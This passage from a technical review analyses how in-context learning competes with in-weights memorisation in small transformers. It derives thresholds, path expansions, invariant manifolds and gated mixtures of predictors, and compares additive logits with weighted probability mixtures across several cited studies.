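$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\, e^{-\beta_0} \approx I_K(\tau), \qquad I_K(\tau) = 2\int_0^{\tau} c_1(t)\, dt$$

The left side is $t_{\text{ICL}}$, the time that ICL would take if the MLP memorised nothing. The right side increases at the same rate as time while $c_1$ is one half, and more slowly as $c_1$ falls. If the MLP memorises quickly enough, the right side levels off before it reaches $t_{\text{ICL}}$, and the network never learns in context. ICL therefore requires $t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$, and $I_K(\infty)$ measures how long the MLP takes to memorise $K$ pairs.

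Suppose that $c_1$ falls exponentially. With $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is then about 250 in the model's units of time.

| Memorisation time $I_K(\infty)$ | Time at which ICL arrives |
|---|---|
| 200 | Never |
| 255 | 1,003 |
| 300 | 538 |
| 500 | 347 |
| 1,000 | 288 |

ICL arrives very late only when the memorisation time is just above 250. Most runs near the threshold should therefore acquire ICL fairly early or not at all. Small differences in $\beta_0$ determine which happens, because $t_{\text{ICL}}$ depends exponentially on $\beta_0$. This exponential dependence should also give arrival times a long tail.

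The threshold also depends on how memorisation time grows with $K$. No existing theory predicted this, so Nguyen and Reddy trained standalone MLPs on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. $I_K(\infty)$ was finite throughout, so the MLPs had enough capacity, and it grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$. Since $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is proportional to $N$, the two times are equal when $K^{0.7}$ is proportional to $N$. The threshold $K^*$ should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$, and doubling the number of demonstrations should multiply it by 2.7.

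The same theory also covers an MLP with too little capacity to memorise all the pairs. Its $c_1$ stays above zero, so the model continues to progress towards ICL and eventually acquires it. A skewed distribution can have the same effect, because when frequencies follow a Zipfian law with an exponent of at most 1, much of the loss comes from rare pairs that the MLP has not memorised. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a Zipfian distribution can support both kinds of learning.

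### Why in-context learning can fade

Once the network can copy, the competition reverses and copying slows memorisation. The remaining loss is approximately $c_3 e^{-w}$, where $c_3$ is the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training items and $m$ is the memory logit in favour of an item's correct label. At $w = 5$, the factor $e^{-w}$ makes the gradient for memorisation about 150 times smaller, but not zero.

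Without regularisation, $w$ keeps growing ever more slowly and ICL persists. Nguyen and Reddy added an $L_2$ penalty, a standard form of regularisation that pulls weights towards zero. With a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$, the loss pushes $w$ up with force $c_3 e^{-w}$ and the penalty pushes it down with force $\lambda w$. The two balance when

$$w e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

As the MLP memorises, $c_3$ falls, and the balance point falls with it. For $\lambda = 0.001$ the values are:

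| $c_3$ | Output strength $w$ at balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

The network loses ICL because, once the memory logit fits the training data, copying no longer reduces the loss enough to outweigh the penalty on $w$. The memory logit also lowers accuracy on new items, because the MLP has no label for them but still produces a logit, which is as likely to be wrong as right. Accuracy falls to chance once these arbitrary logits are larger than the context logit.

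In the transformer, ICL faded only when Nguyen and Reddy regularised the attention parameters more heavily than the MLP. Heavier regularisation made it fade sooner, and too much prevented it from forming. Reddy had not seen ICL fade in the two-layer network, and suggested that larger networks might lose it by slowly memorising their training data. In the later theory, slow memorisation also makes ICL fade, but only with regularisation. In larger networks, a single penalty acts on both circuits, so its effects on the two are hard to separate.

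### The tests on the original transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions on the transformer itself, where the MLP still processes the attention output.

| Prediction from the smaller model | Result in the transformer |
|---|---|
| The threshold $K^*$ grows as $N^{1.43}$ | Measured exponent 1.41 |
| The time to acquire ICL is proportional to $N$ | Median over about 100 runs at each $N$ grew linearly |
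| Acquisition times have a long tail | Found at each $N$ |
| Near the threshold, runs acquire ICL early or never | Two groups among about 250 runs |
| ICL and IWL losses follow a fixed relation once ICL has formed | Close match in runs where ICL later faded |
| ICL often fails if every prompt has 50 labels of each kind | Many more runs failed, and the threshold rose greatly |

The match on the threshold exponent is impressive because the researchers obtained the 0.7 from MLPs without an attention layer and used it to predict the behaviour of a network with one. It suggests that the MLP memorises in the transformer much as it would alone, at least until ICL forms. That supports independence during learning, but other rules for combining the two outputs would give the same prediction. The threshold is where memorisation time equals $t_{\text{ICL}}$, and it would be in the same place under any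 rule by which a finished memory removes the error that drives copying. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain a similar threshold as a race between circuits, but they use a gated mixture of probabilities instead of a sum of logits.

The exponent also depends on the task. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that the time before ICL emerged grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 in a recall task that required a two-layer induction head. With the same memorisation law, the threshold exponent would be about 3.2 instead of 1.43, whether or not the logits add. On their own task, Nguyen and Reddy found linear growth in a two-layer transformer as well.

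The linear growth and the long tail cannot test additivity, because the researchers generated new items at every training step in those experiments. The MLP therefore had nothing to memorise, and only the attention head contributed. The two groups of runs near the threshold involve memory, but the same race that explains the exponent also explains them.

Balancing the labels tests how the attention head starts to learn. The query is one of the demonstrations, so if 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the query's label is +1 with probability 0.55. Even a head that attends equally to all items can use this imbalance, which pushes $w$ above zero. With exactly 50 labels of each kind, this push disappears, and $w$ and $\beta$ may both become negative. If they do, the head ignores the query's copy and reverses the sum of the other 99 labels, which always has the opposite sign to the copy's label. This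 gives the right answer, but by at most $|w|/99$ nats. Many runs fail, which supports this account of the attention head but provides little evidence about how its output combines with memory.

Only the relation between the losses depends on how the network combines the two logits in its output. After ICL has formed, a new item with a copy in the prompt has a loss of about $e^{-w}$. On the IWL test, the prompt has no copy, and a head with large $\beta$ attends to whichever item happens to be most similar. Its label is right half the time, with almost no loss, and wrong half the time, with a loss of about $w$. The average is $w/2$, so

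$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2} \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{ICL}}$$

At $w = 4$, for example, the ICL loss is about 0.018 and the IWL loss is about 2. After ICL has faded, the same formula holds with the two losses swapped, because the MLP's predictions for new items are confident but arbitrary.

The derivation assumes that the memory logit is negligible in the first period and the context logit in the second. When one term is negligible, adding the two gives nearly the same answer as selecting the larger one, so even this test is weak evidence for addition. The informative cases are those where both terms matter. If memory and context each support the right label by 3 nats, each alone gives it a probability of 95%. Adding the logits gives 99.8%, while any weighted average of the two probabilities stays at 95%. A direct test would compare logits for trained and new items, with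 and without a copy in the prompt, and none of the six tests does this.

The derivation also shows how the IWL test can underestimate memory. If the MLP contributes 1 nat toward the right label and the head contributes 4 nats toward a randomly chosen label, the network is right only half the time, which is chance, even though the MLP alone would always be right.

### Shared circuits and prompts that direct memory

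The independence assumption fails in the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, which could use memorised pairings only when the correct label was in the prompt. The network attended from the query to the memorised label and copied that label to the output. Memory therefore contributes a lot to a label's logit when the label is in the prompt and almost nothing when it is not, which a memory logit computed from the query alone cannot reproduce.

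ICL and this form of memory also share parts of the network. Singh and colleagues took versions of the network saved throughout training and replaced each one's second layer with the second layer from the end of training. Except for versions from the initial flat phase, each behaved almost as it had before the replacement, even though the network had moved from ICL to memory by the end of training. The change happened in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. Second-layer heads that had copied labels for ICL kept copying labels for memory.

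In the additive model, learning from memory can only slow ICL down, but in experiments by Singh and colleagues it helped. When they changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only ICL could work, the network stalled for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on fixed labels. However, a network that had fully formed the memorised strategy never acquired ICL when they moved it to data that allowed both strategies.

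They also explain the loss of ICL without regularisation. Their mathematical model has two strategies that share some components, a penalty for keeping both, and a small long-run advantage for memory. ICL forms first because it is faster to learn, and memory later displaces it. In their main experiments, the query and its demonstration were usually different drawings of the same character, which makes matching harder. When they used identical drawings, ICL lasted. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the match is always exact, and ICL faded only under heavier regularisation of attention. The two results are compatible, and ICL may fade for either reason.

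A different difficulty arises when the demonstrations show which memorised fact to use. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a task in which a one-layer transformer must infer a hidden relation from the prompt and then retrieve the answer from a frozen MLP. A sum could still work in some such tasks. For example, if the demonstrations pair countries with capitals and the query is Poland, the context part could raise the logits of all capitals and the memory part those of everything connected with Poland, giving Warsaw the highest total.

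But suppose the demonstrations pair each letter with the next letter of the alphabet, and the query is C. Memory links C to both B and D, so the context part must favour D. If the query is E, the context part must favour F, or D if the demonstrations pair each letter with the previous one. This requires knowledge of the alphabet, which comes from the weights. The logit may still have a definite value for each letter, but we can no longer split it into a memory part that reads only the query and a context part that only copies labels.

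## Separate paths through the weights of small transformers

Nguyen and Reddy assumed that a memory logit and a context logit add together. In a transformer with attention layers but no MLPs, a sum follows from the architecture. Once we fix where each attention head attends, every logit is a sum of separate contributions, each from one token in the prompt. Elhage and colleagues derived these contributions by multiplying out the model's matrices, a method they call path expansion. They left out layer normalisation, which most models use to rescale the residual stream.

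### Path expansion

A transformer with no layers has only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Its logits are $W_U W_E\, x$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $x$ is a vector with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It stores statistics about bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens.

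With one attention layer, the logits at the last position $T$ become

$$z = W_U W_E\, x_T + \sum_h \sum_{j \le T} A^h_{Tj}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, x_j$$

Here $A^h_{Tj}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head adds to the residual stream after reading a token. The term before the sum is the direct path. Every other term is a path from a token in the prompt through one head to the logits. If we record the attention weights on one run and hold them fixed on the next, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

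Suppose a text mentions Harry Lime and later ends with the word "Harry". The direct path might give "Potter" a logit 3 nats higher than "Lime", because "Harry Potter" was common in training. Suppose also that an attention head would add 5 nats to a token's logit if it attended only to that token. If it gives "Lime" 80% of its attention, it adds 4 nats to the logit for "Lime". "Lime" then leads "Potter" by 1 nat, with 4 nats from the prompt and −3 from the association learned in training.

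The division between memory and prompt is less strict in trained models. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path mostly stores the bigram statistics that other components do not already supply, so it does not contain everything the model has memorised about token pairs. The heads also use memorised statistics. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning they raised the logit of the token they attended to, but they used knowledge from training to attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next.

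One table determines where each head attends, and another determines which logits it raises. This separation causes characteristic errors. For example, a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because neither table contains all three words.

A second attention layer adds paths that go through two heads. A model with 12 heads in each layer has 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length reduce the loss by saving the attention weights, then running the model several times with those weights fixed, allowing longer paths each time. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads reduced the loss very little, and the important paths went through only one head, in the second layer.

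### Global and prompt-specific bigrams

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, built a task that needs both a memorised table and copying. They generated sequences from 65 possible characters using bigram frequencies from Shakespeare, but in each sequence a few trigger characters were always followed by output characters chosen separately for that sequence. A model can memorise the ordinary bigrams but has to find each trigger's output in the prompt. After an output's first appearance, a two-layer transformer predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

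To find where the model stored each kind of information, they treated its weight matrices as associative memories:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

This matrix stores a link of strength $\alpha_{ij}$ from vector $u_i$ to vector $v_j$. If the vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, then $v_j^\top W u_i = \alpha_{ij}$, so we can read each link separately. Random vectors with many dimensions are close enough to orthogonal. With the 128 dimensions used here, the dot product of two random vectors is typically about 0.09.

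Bietti and colleagues then showed how a simplified model could solve the task. Two attention matrices and an output matrix form an induction head. A linear feed-forward layer, in place of the usual MLP, stores the bigrams:

$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$$

where $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ is the probability that $j$ follows $i$ in ordinary text, and $w_E$ and $w_U$ are the input and output vectors of a character. The residual stream adds the two predictions.

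Whether a plain sum is good enough depends on the triggers. If they never change, the feed-forward layer can simply omit them, and the induction head alone determines what follows a trigger. If they vary, the model has to work out whether an earlier pair was a rule of the sequence or an ordinary bigram. Suppose that character $o$ has followed character $i$, and that this makes $i$ a trigger with probability $r$. The ideal prediction gives $o$ a probability of $r + (1-r)\,\pi_b(o \mid i)$. To get there from the memorised bigrams, the induction head must raise the logit of $o$ by

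$$\log\left(1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)\,\pi_b(o \mid i)}\right)$$

With $r = 0.9$, this is 6.8 nats if $o$ follows $i$ 1% of the time in ordinary text, but only 2.9 nats if it does so half the time. A head that adds the same amount to every token it copies cannot produce both values, because the right amount depends on the memorised probability.

Accordingly, the trained models mostly followed the induction head, but they tended to follow the bigram statistics when the retrieved character was already among the most likely ordinary successors. Late in training, the feed-forward matrix also moved away from the pure bigram table. Bietti and colleagues suggest that it had begun to use the induction head's output, which is part of its input, to distinguish the two cases. If so, the memory part that the feed-forward layer computes no longer depends only on the current character.

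The model learned the global bigrams before the induction head. Within the induction head, the output matrix had to be learned before the attention matrices. When the researchers froze the output matrix, the attention matrices learned nothing, because attending to the right character is useless until the model can turn that character into a prediction. In-context learning was slower when there were fewer triggers, when the triggers were rare characters, and when they varied between sequences.

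In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2024) analyze a similar construction, where each candidate's logit is the sum of an attention term and a memory term, $\log \pi_b$. They argue that the memory term can only suppress tokens, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. But adding the same constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the sign of the memory term alone doesn't show whether it suppresses a token.

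The difference in size between the two terms matters more. A token with a bigram probability of 0.1 has a memory term of −2.3, while the attention term is below 1 because it is a share of attention. The attention term can therefore rarely outweigh the memory term unless the model scales up the head's output. The attention term also depends on where the pair appears in the prompt, so the same demonstration can add different amounts to the logit. This happens because the first-layer head in this construction gives some attention to every earlier token. For a first occurrence, the match score is about 0.58 if the copied token is at position 3 and 0.03 if it is at position 100.

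### Feed-forward layers and generic words

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024), the two predictions compete directly. After a trigger, the next token is either the output chosen for that sequence or, with probability $\alpha$, a generic token that is the same in all sequences. The generic token is like "the", which is likely to follow "to" whatever came earlier.

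With $\alpha = 0.5$, a trained two-layer transformer gave the generic token a probability of about one half, the correct value. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the sequence's own output a probability of about 0.98. That output's margin over the generic token rose from roughly 0 to at least 3.9 nats. The attention head had learned to attend to earlier appearances of the correct output and skip the generic token, even though both followed the trigger equally often.

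A plain sum works well for this task because, once the head has found the correct output, the ideal margin between the two candidates is always the same. The feed-forward layer can therefore add a fixed amount to the generic token regardless of the rest of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues explain the division of labour between layers by how quickly each can learn the generic token. They analysed a simpler model whose logits are the sum of an attention part and a linear feed-forward part. After one training step on $m$ sequences, the feed-forward part favours the generic token by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, and does so reliably even with a small sample. The corresponding signal in the attention part is smaller by a factor of $N$, the number of ordinary tokens, and takes on the order of $N$ sequences to distinguish from noise. Once the feed-forward part has learned the generic token,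 the next training step directs attention towards the correct outputs.

Memory can also end up in attention layers. In a model without feed-forward layers, the attention layer's value matrix, which transforms what a head reads, stored both kinds of information. The generic token occupied a single direction in that matrix, and removing this direction left the model predicting almost entirely from the prompt.

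Chen and colleagues also tested Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, using a method by Sharma and colleagues that replaces feed-forward matrices with simpler approximations. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the approximation reduced the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. The margin of "Spain" over "the" went from −1.8 to 2.4 nats. "Spain" does not appear in the prompt, so the model must have recalled it from its weights. Yet Chen and colleagues count factual recall as reasoning because it combines several tokens, and they call an association distributional only if it depends on the last token alone. Their split therefore separates the last token from the rest of the prompt, which differs from separating in-weights from in-context learning.

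On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same treatment raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. If the approximation only removed memorised distractions, accuracy should not have fallen.

### Four directions in a two-layer transformer

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* analyses a case in which the direct path stores the memorised pairs and an induction head does the copying. Each prompt contains four complete pairs of tokens and the first token of a fifth, which the model has to complete. Common tokens have a fixed partner that the model can memorise. Rare tokens have no fixed partner, and their embeddings change with every sequence, so the model can only copy from the prompt.

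The transformer has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. The paper describes its weights as combinations of elementary operations. A head can attend to the same token as the current one, to that token's memorised partner, to the same position, or to the previous position. This gives 4 directions in the first layer. In the second layer, the query and the key can each use either the original token or what the first head retrieved, so there are four combinations for each of the four operations, or $4 \times 4 = 16$ directions. The output layer can read from four places and either copy the token there or map it to its partner, which gives 8 more. The total is 28 directions, compared with about 50,000 learnable parameters.

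By Theorem 1, if the weights are a combination of these 28 directions, the average training gradient is also such a combination, so training never leaves this set, which is called an invariant manifold. The proof uses symmetries of the data. Exchanging one pair of partners for another, or shifting a pair to a different position, gives an equally likely sequence. The average gradient must therefore stay the same under these changes, and only combinations of the elementary operations have this property.

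During training, only four of the 28 coefficients grew appreciably:

- $\alpha$ makes the first head attend to the previous token.
- $\beta$ makes the second head match the query to a token that the first head has recorded.
- $\gamma$ turns the token retrieved by the second head into an output.
- $\delta$ maps the query directly to its memorised partner.

The directions $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together form an induction head, while $\delta$ is a direct path. The logits are then exactly

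$$z = z_{\text{ICL}}(\alpha, \beta, \gamma) + \delta\, C e_q$$

where $e_q$ is the query's embedding. The matrix $C$ maps a common token to its partner and a rare token to zero. For a common query, memory adds $\delta$ nats to the partner's logit and nothing to any other.

The researchers tested this description by deleting everything except chosen directions from a network trained on 90% rare tokens.

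| Directions kept | ICL test accuracy | IWL test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| $\alpha, \beta$ | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| $\alpha, \gamma$ | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| $\beta, \gamma$ | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The induction head accounts for nearly all of the ICL accuracy, and it needs all three of its directions. In the IWL column, the full network surprisingly scored 0.22, while $\delta$ alone scored 0.99. The memorised pairs were in the weights, but the induction head probably copied a wrong token from the prompt and outweighed $\delta$.

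In another experiment, the researchers reset all the other directions to zero after each training step. ICL and IWL developed much as they had in the unrestricted network, so these four numbers are enough to reproduce how the two abilities emerged in this task.

### How memory slows the induction head

The direction $\delta$ grows first, since a single number is enough to answer every query about a memorised pair. Theorem 2 gives its effect on the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries that are rare tokens, and $f_v$ the fraction of common queries whose correct answer in that sequence differs from the memorised partner. Once memory is in place,

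$$\text{ICL gradient with memory} \approx \big(f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v\big) \times \text{ICL gradient without memory}$$

The factor is the share of queries that memory does not solve. For rare queries, the memory term is zero and the gradient stays the same. For common queries with an unusual answer, memory supports the wrong token, so the error remains and still drives copying. For the other common queries, memory already gives the right answer, so almost nothing is left to learn.

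With $f_r = 0.1$ and $f_v = 0.1$, rare queries make up 10% of the data and common queries with an unusual answer make up 9%. The factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If it applied equally to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ throughout, the induction head would take about 5.3 times as long to form. In the network with 90% rare tokens and no unusual answers, the factor was 0.9, so memory hardly slowed the induction head's formation.

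In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the MLP can eventually memorise every item, which can stop in-context learning from ever forming. Here the model can never memorise the rare tokens, so the gradient does not fall to zero and memorisation only delays the formation of the induction head.

The formula is exact only in a limit. One error term is of order $|V| e^{-\delta}$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With the experiment's 80 tokens, this is about 0.5 at $\delta = 5$ and 0.004 at $\delta = 10$, so memory has to be very strong before the formula is accurate. The proof also assumes that the query's memorised partner never appears in an unrelated pair in the prompt. Without that assumption, the formula has another error of order $n(1-f_r)/|V^c|$, for $n$ demonstrations and $|V^c|$ common tokens. With 4 demonstrations, 16 common tokens and $f_r = 0.1$, this error is about 0.23, up to an unknown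 constant, while the factor itself is only 0.19.

Theorem 3 shows that the ICL gradient is proportional to burstiness, the number of times $b$ that the relevant pair appears in the prompt. Each copy gives the induction head the same learning signal, while the signals from unrelated pairs average out to zero. This holds when the prompt contains many more than $b$ pairs. Otherwise, the copies take a noticeable share of attention from one another. The theorem gives a reason for Chan and colleagues' finding that bursty sequences favour in-context learning.

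### What the theorems assume

The exact split between $\delta$ and the induction head depends on several idealisations:

- Token embeddings are orthonormal, so adding to one token's logit leaves the others unchanged.
- The matrices that determine what each head writes are fixed, and each head writes to its own part of the residual stream.
- All memorised associations are interchangeable.
- The core analysis has no MLPs or layer normalisation.
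- The gradient is an average over unlimited data.

If each head gets its own part of the residual stream, the required width doubles with every layer, assuming one head per layer. The two-layer network needed 128 dimensions and a five-layer one needed 1,024, so a twelve-layer network would need about 131,000. Real models have to reuse the same dimensions for different purposes, which lets paths interfere with one another.

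Because the associations are interchangeable, one number, $\delta$, describes the strength of every memorised pair. The analysis therefore can't represent a network that memorises common pairs but not rarer ones, as Chan and colleagues' network did with a Zipfian distribution. The paper extends its main theorem to MLPs and layer normalisation, but only when their weights have a matching structure. It only sketches the extension to value matrices that change during training.

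The theorem shows that a network that starts on the manifold stays there, but not that a network starting from random weights, as in ordinary training, moves towards it. In the experiments the weights did become aligned with the manifold, but these covered only small networks on this kind of task.

### Attention patterns and independence

A sum over paths treats the attention weights as given, although they depend on the prompt. In the Harry Lime example, suppose we change the earlier "Harry Lime" to "Tom Lime". The induction head no longer has a match, and its attention to "Lime" might fall from 80% to 10%. Its contribution would then fall from 4 nats to 0.5, and "Potter" would lead by 2.5 nats. If we kept the old attention weights, we would still predict that "Lime" leads by 1 nat.

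The earlier "Harry" was therefore essential to the answer, yet the path expansion attributes almost nothing to it. "Harry" affected the logits by helping to determine where the second head attended, while the 4 nats belong to the path that starts at "Lime". Elhage and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interaction between heads. One head can pass on information that another has moved, which the expansion represents as a longer path. A head can also change where another attends, as the first head did here, and no separate path represents that effect.

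Paths also compete for attention, because each head's attention weights must sum to 1. Adding a second match to the prompt can halve the contribution of the first, even if the first is unchanged.

Attention weights can themselves contain memory. When Bietti and colleagues used the same triggers in every sequence, the induction head responded only to those triggers, so its weights had stored which characters to look up. Similarly, the first layer in Wang and Sato's construction has a link to the previous token only for tokens the model encountered in training, so the induction head does not activate for an unfamiliar token. In both cases, an association from training determines how much the prompt contributes.

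Training can also link paths. A three-layer version of the network in *Invariant Learning Dynamics* can build an induction head from any two of its layers. Which one formed depended on the initial weights. A large initial value in one direction sometimes helped an induction head that did not use that direction. The researchers suggest that the large value strengthened another rival of that head's main competitor.

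The direct path is the only path whose contribution is not multiplied by an attention weight. Without layer normalisation, its contribution to a given logit depends only on the prompt's last token. With layer normalisation, it also depends on the rest of the prompt, because the model divides the whole residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. If the heads double that size, the direct path's contribution to the "Potter" logit falls from 3 nats to 1.5.

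## Weighted mixtures of two predictors

Chan, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the image-label task, average two probability distributions instead of adding two logits:

$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\, g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\big)\, h(\tilde x)$$

Here $x$ is the query and $\tilde x$ is the whole input, including the demonstrations. The memory predictor $g$ is a table with a separate label distribution for each query, and does not use the demonstrations. The context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the prompt. The gate $\alpha$ is the weight on memory, between 0 and 1, and can differ for every input. If $g$ gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9, $h$ gives it 0.1 and the gate is 0.3, the model gives Warsaw a probability of $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$.

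The context predictor gives more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query:

$$h(\tilde x) = \epsilon + (1 - C\epsilon)\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{e^{-d(x_l,\, x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{-d(x_j,\, x)}}\; y_l$$

There are $L$ demonstrations and $C$ possible labels. $d$ is a learned distance, and $y_l$ is a vector with a 1 for the label of demonstration $l$. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps every label's probability above zero, since a probability of zero could make the loss infinite. The sum works like the attention head in Nguyen and Reddy's model, but it outputs a probability rather than a logit.

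### How accurate each predictor can be

The context predictor cannot match perfectly, because Chan, Chen and colleagues limit the distance $d$ to at most $2\sqrt{B}$ for a constant $B$. A matching demonstration therefore gets at most $e^{2\sqrt{B}}$ times the weight of any other. If $k$ of the $L$ labels in the prompt are wrong for the query, the loss of $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}}+\epsilon(C-1)\;\le\; \text{loss} \;\le\; -\log\left((1-\epsilon C)\frac{L-k}{L}+\epsilon\right)$$

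The lower bound corresponds to the sharpest matching allowed, and the upper bound to equal weight on all the labels. If every label is wrong, the loss is $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The memory predictor improves with $N_x$, the number of training examples of the query. Its loss approaches the lowest value that any predictor could reach from the query alone, and the excess over that value is at most about $\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}$. Chan, Chen and colleagues plot the bounds for eight demonstrations, ten labels, $\epsilon = 0.001$, $B = 1$ and a query that has its usual label 99.9% of the time. With those settings, the formulas give:

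| Wrong labels among the eight | Context loss (nats) | Training examples after which memory is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 180 to 1,900 |
| 4 | 0.13 to 0.70 | 20 to 200 |
| 7 | 0.49 to 2.08 | At most about 33 |
| 8 | 6.9 | None needed |

Memory eventually reaches a lower loss than the context predictor in every row because of the limit on matching. With $B = 25$, the lower bound for one wrong label would be 0.009 nats, about the same as the lowest loss that memory can reach, so a well-trained context predictor might never do worse than memory.

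### How training can set the gate

The ideal gate in this theory is a switch that equals 1 for inputs where the memory predictor has the lower expected loss on new data, and 0 otherwise. But a weighted mixture can have a lower loss than a switch. Suppose each predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, and one is right exactly when the other is wrong. Each has an average loss of 2.3 nats, but an equal mixture always gives the right label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

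A model in training has no access to its test error. But if it meets each example once, its prediction for a new example depends only on earlier ones, so every training loss is also a small test. Chan, Chen and colleagues use this to analyse an algorithm that updates $g$, $h$ and $\alpha$ separately. They measure its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of all three in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of examples $N$, so that its average loss approaches the best fixed choice's. The gate's own loss on each example is

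$$m_t(\alpha) = \alpha(\tilde x_t)\,\big(\text{loss of } g - \text{loss of } h\big)$$

Since this is linear in $\alpha$, the best fixed gate selects the predictor with the lower total loss on that input. The regret of the whole algorithm is at most the sum of the regrets of its three learners. If all three are no-regret learners, the gate's choices are eventually almost as good as if they had been based on the test errors. Simple gradient methods meet this condition for $g$ and $\alpha$ in this setting.

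Comparing total losses can delay the switch to memory. Suppose the context predictor has a loss of 0.1 nats on every encounter with a query, while memory has a loss of 1 nat on each of the first 50 encounters and 0.01 nats on each one after that. Memory is the better predictor from the 51st encounter, but its total loss does not fall below the context predictor's until about the 550th.

The bound on the gate's regret also guarantees nothing when every prompt is new. It is of order $\sqrt{KN}$, where $K$ is the number of distinct inputs, so it grows as fast as $N$ when $K = N$. With only new prompts, the gate has to generalise between them, and Chan, Chen and colleagues need further assumptions to cover that case. Their algorithm also trains each predictor on its own loss, so a good memory does not slow the learning of copying. A transformer trains both on a single loss, which makes them compete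 in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

### Mixing probabilities and adding logits

Suppose there are two candidates and each source alone gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Any weighted mixture also gives 0.9, but adding the logits gives $2 \times \log 9 \approx 4.4$ nats, or a probability of about 0.99. If one source gives 0.99 and the other 0.2, an equal mixture gives 0.595, while adding the logits gives $4.6 - 1.4 = 3.2$ nats, or about 0.96.

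With more candidates, adding the logits favours answers to which both sources give high probability. Suppose memory gives Warsaw and Kraków 0.48 each and Paris 0.04, while the context gives Warsaw and Paris 0.48 each and Kraków 0.04. An equal mixture leaves Warsaw at 0.48, but adding the logits raises it to 0.86.

We should mix the sources if exactly one is reliable and we don't know which, and add their logits if they provide independent evidence. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the weights in a sum of logits must sum to one for the result to be the same whether the sources update on shared evidence before or after we combine them. If both sources get full weight, shared evidence counts twice, which could matter when a prompt repeats a fact from the training data.

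A transformer can implement either rule. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) explains that a softmax over a linear combination of retrieved values cannot in general reproduce a weighted average of probabilities, but that MLP layers could do so by setting each logit to the logarithm of the average. Bietti and colleagues' ideal predictor for trigger characters was such an average, so the amount its induction head had to add depended on the memorised probability.

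The rules are easiest to tell apart on prompts where the two sources agree, because a mixture can never give an answer a higher probability than the larger of the two sources' probabilities. A single prompt where they disagree is less informative. In the example with 0.99 and 0.2, a mixture with a gate of 0.96 on the confident source gives 0.96, the same as adding.

Varying the strength of one source would help distinguish a weighted mixture of probabilities from addition of logits, provided the mixture's gate stays fixed. If memory gives an answer a probability of 0.2, raising the context's probability for that answer from 0.9 to 0.999 moves an equal mixture only from 0.55 to 0.60, but moves the result of adding logits from 0.69 to 0.996. If the gate can change freely with every prompt, a mixture can fit any of these results where memory and context conflict. Accuracy alone is not enough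 to distinguish the two rules, because they often pick the same answer.

### Reference models and shifted labels

Chan, Chen and colleagues tested their theory on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The task had five common classes, which together made up 90% of the queries, and five rare ones. Each input was a noisy version of its class's fixed vector. Each prompt contained one demonstration, which belonged to the query's class 90% of the time.

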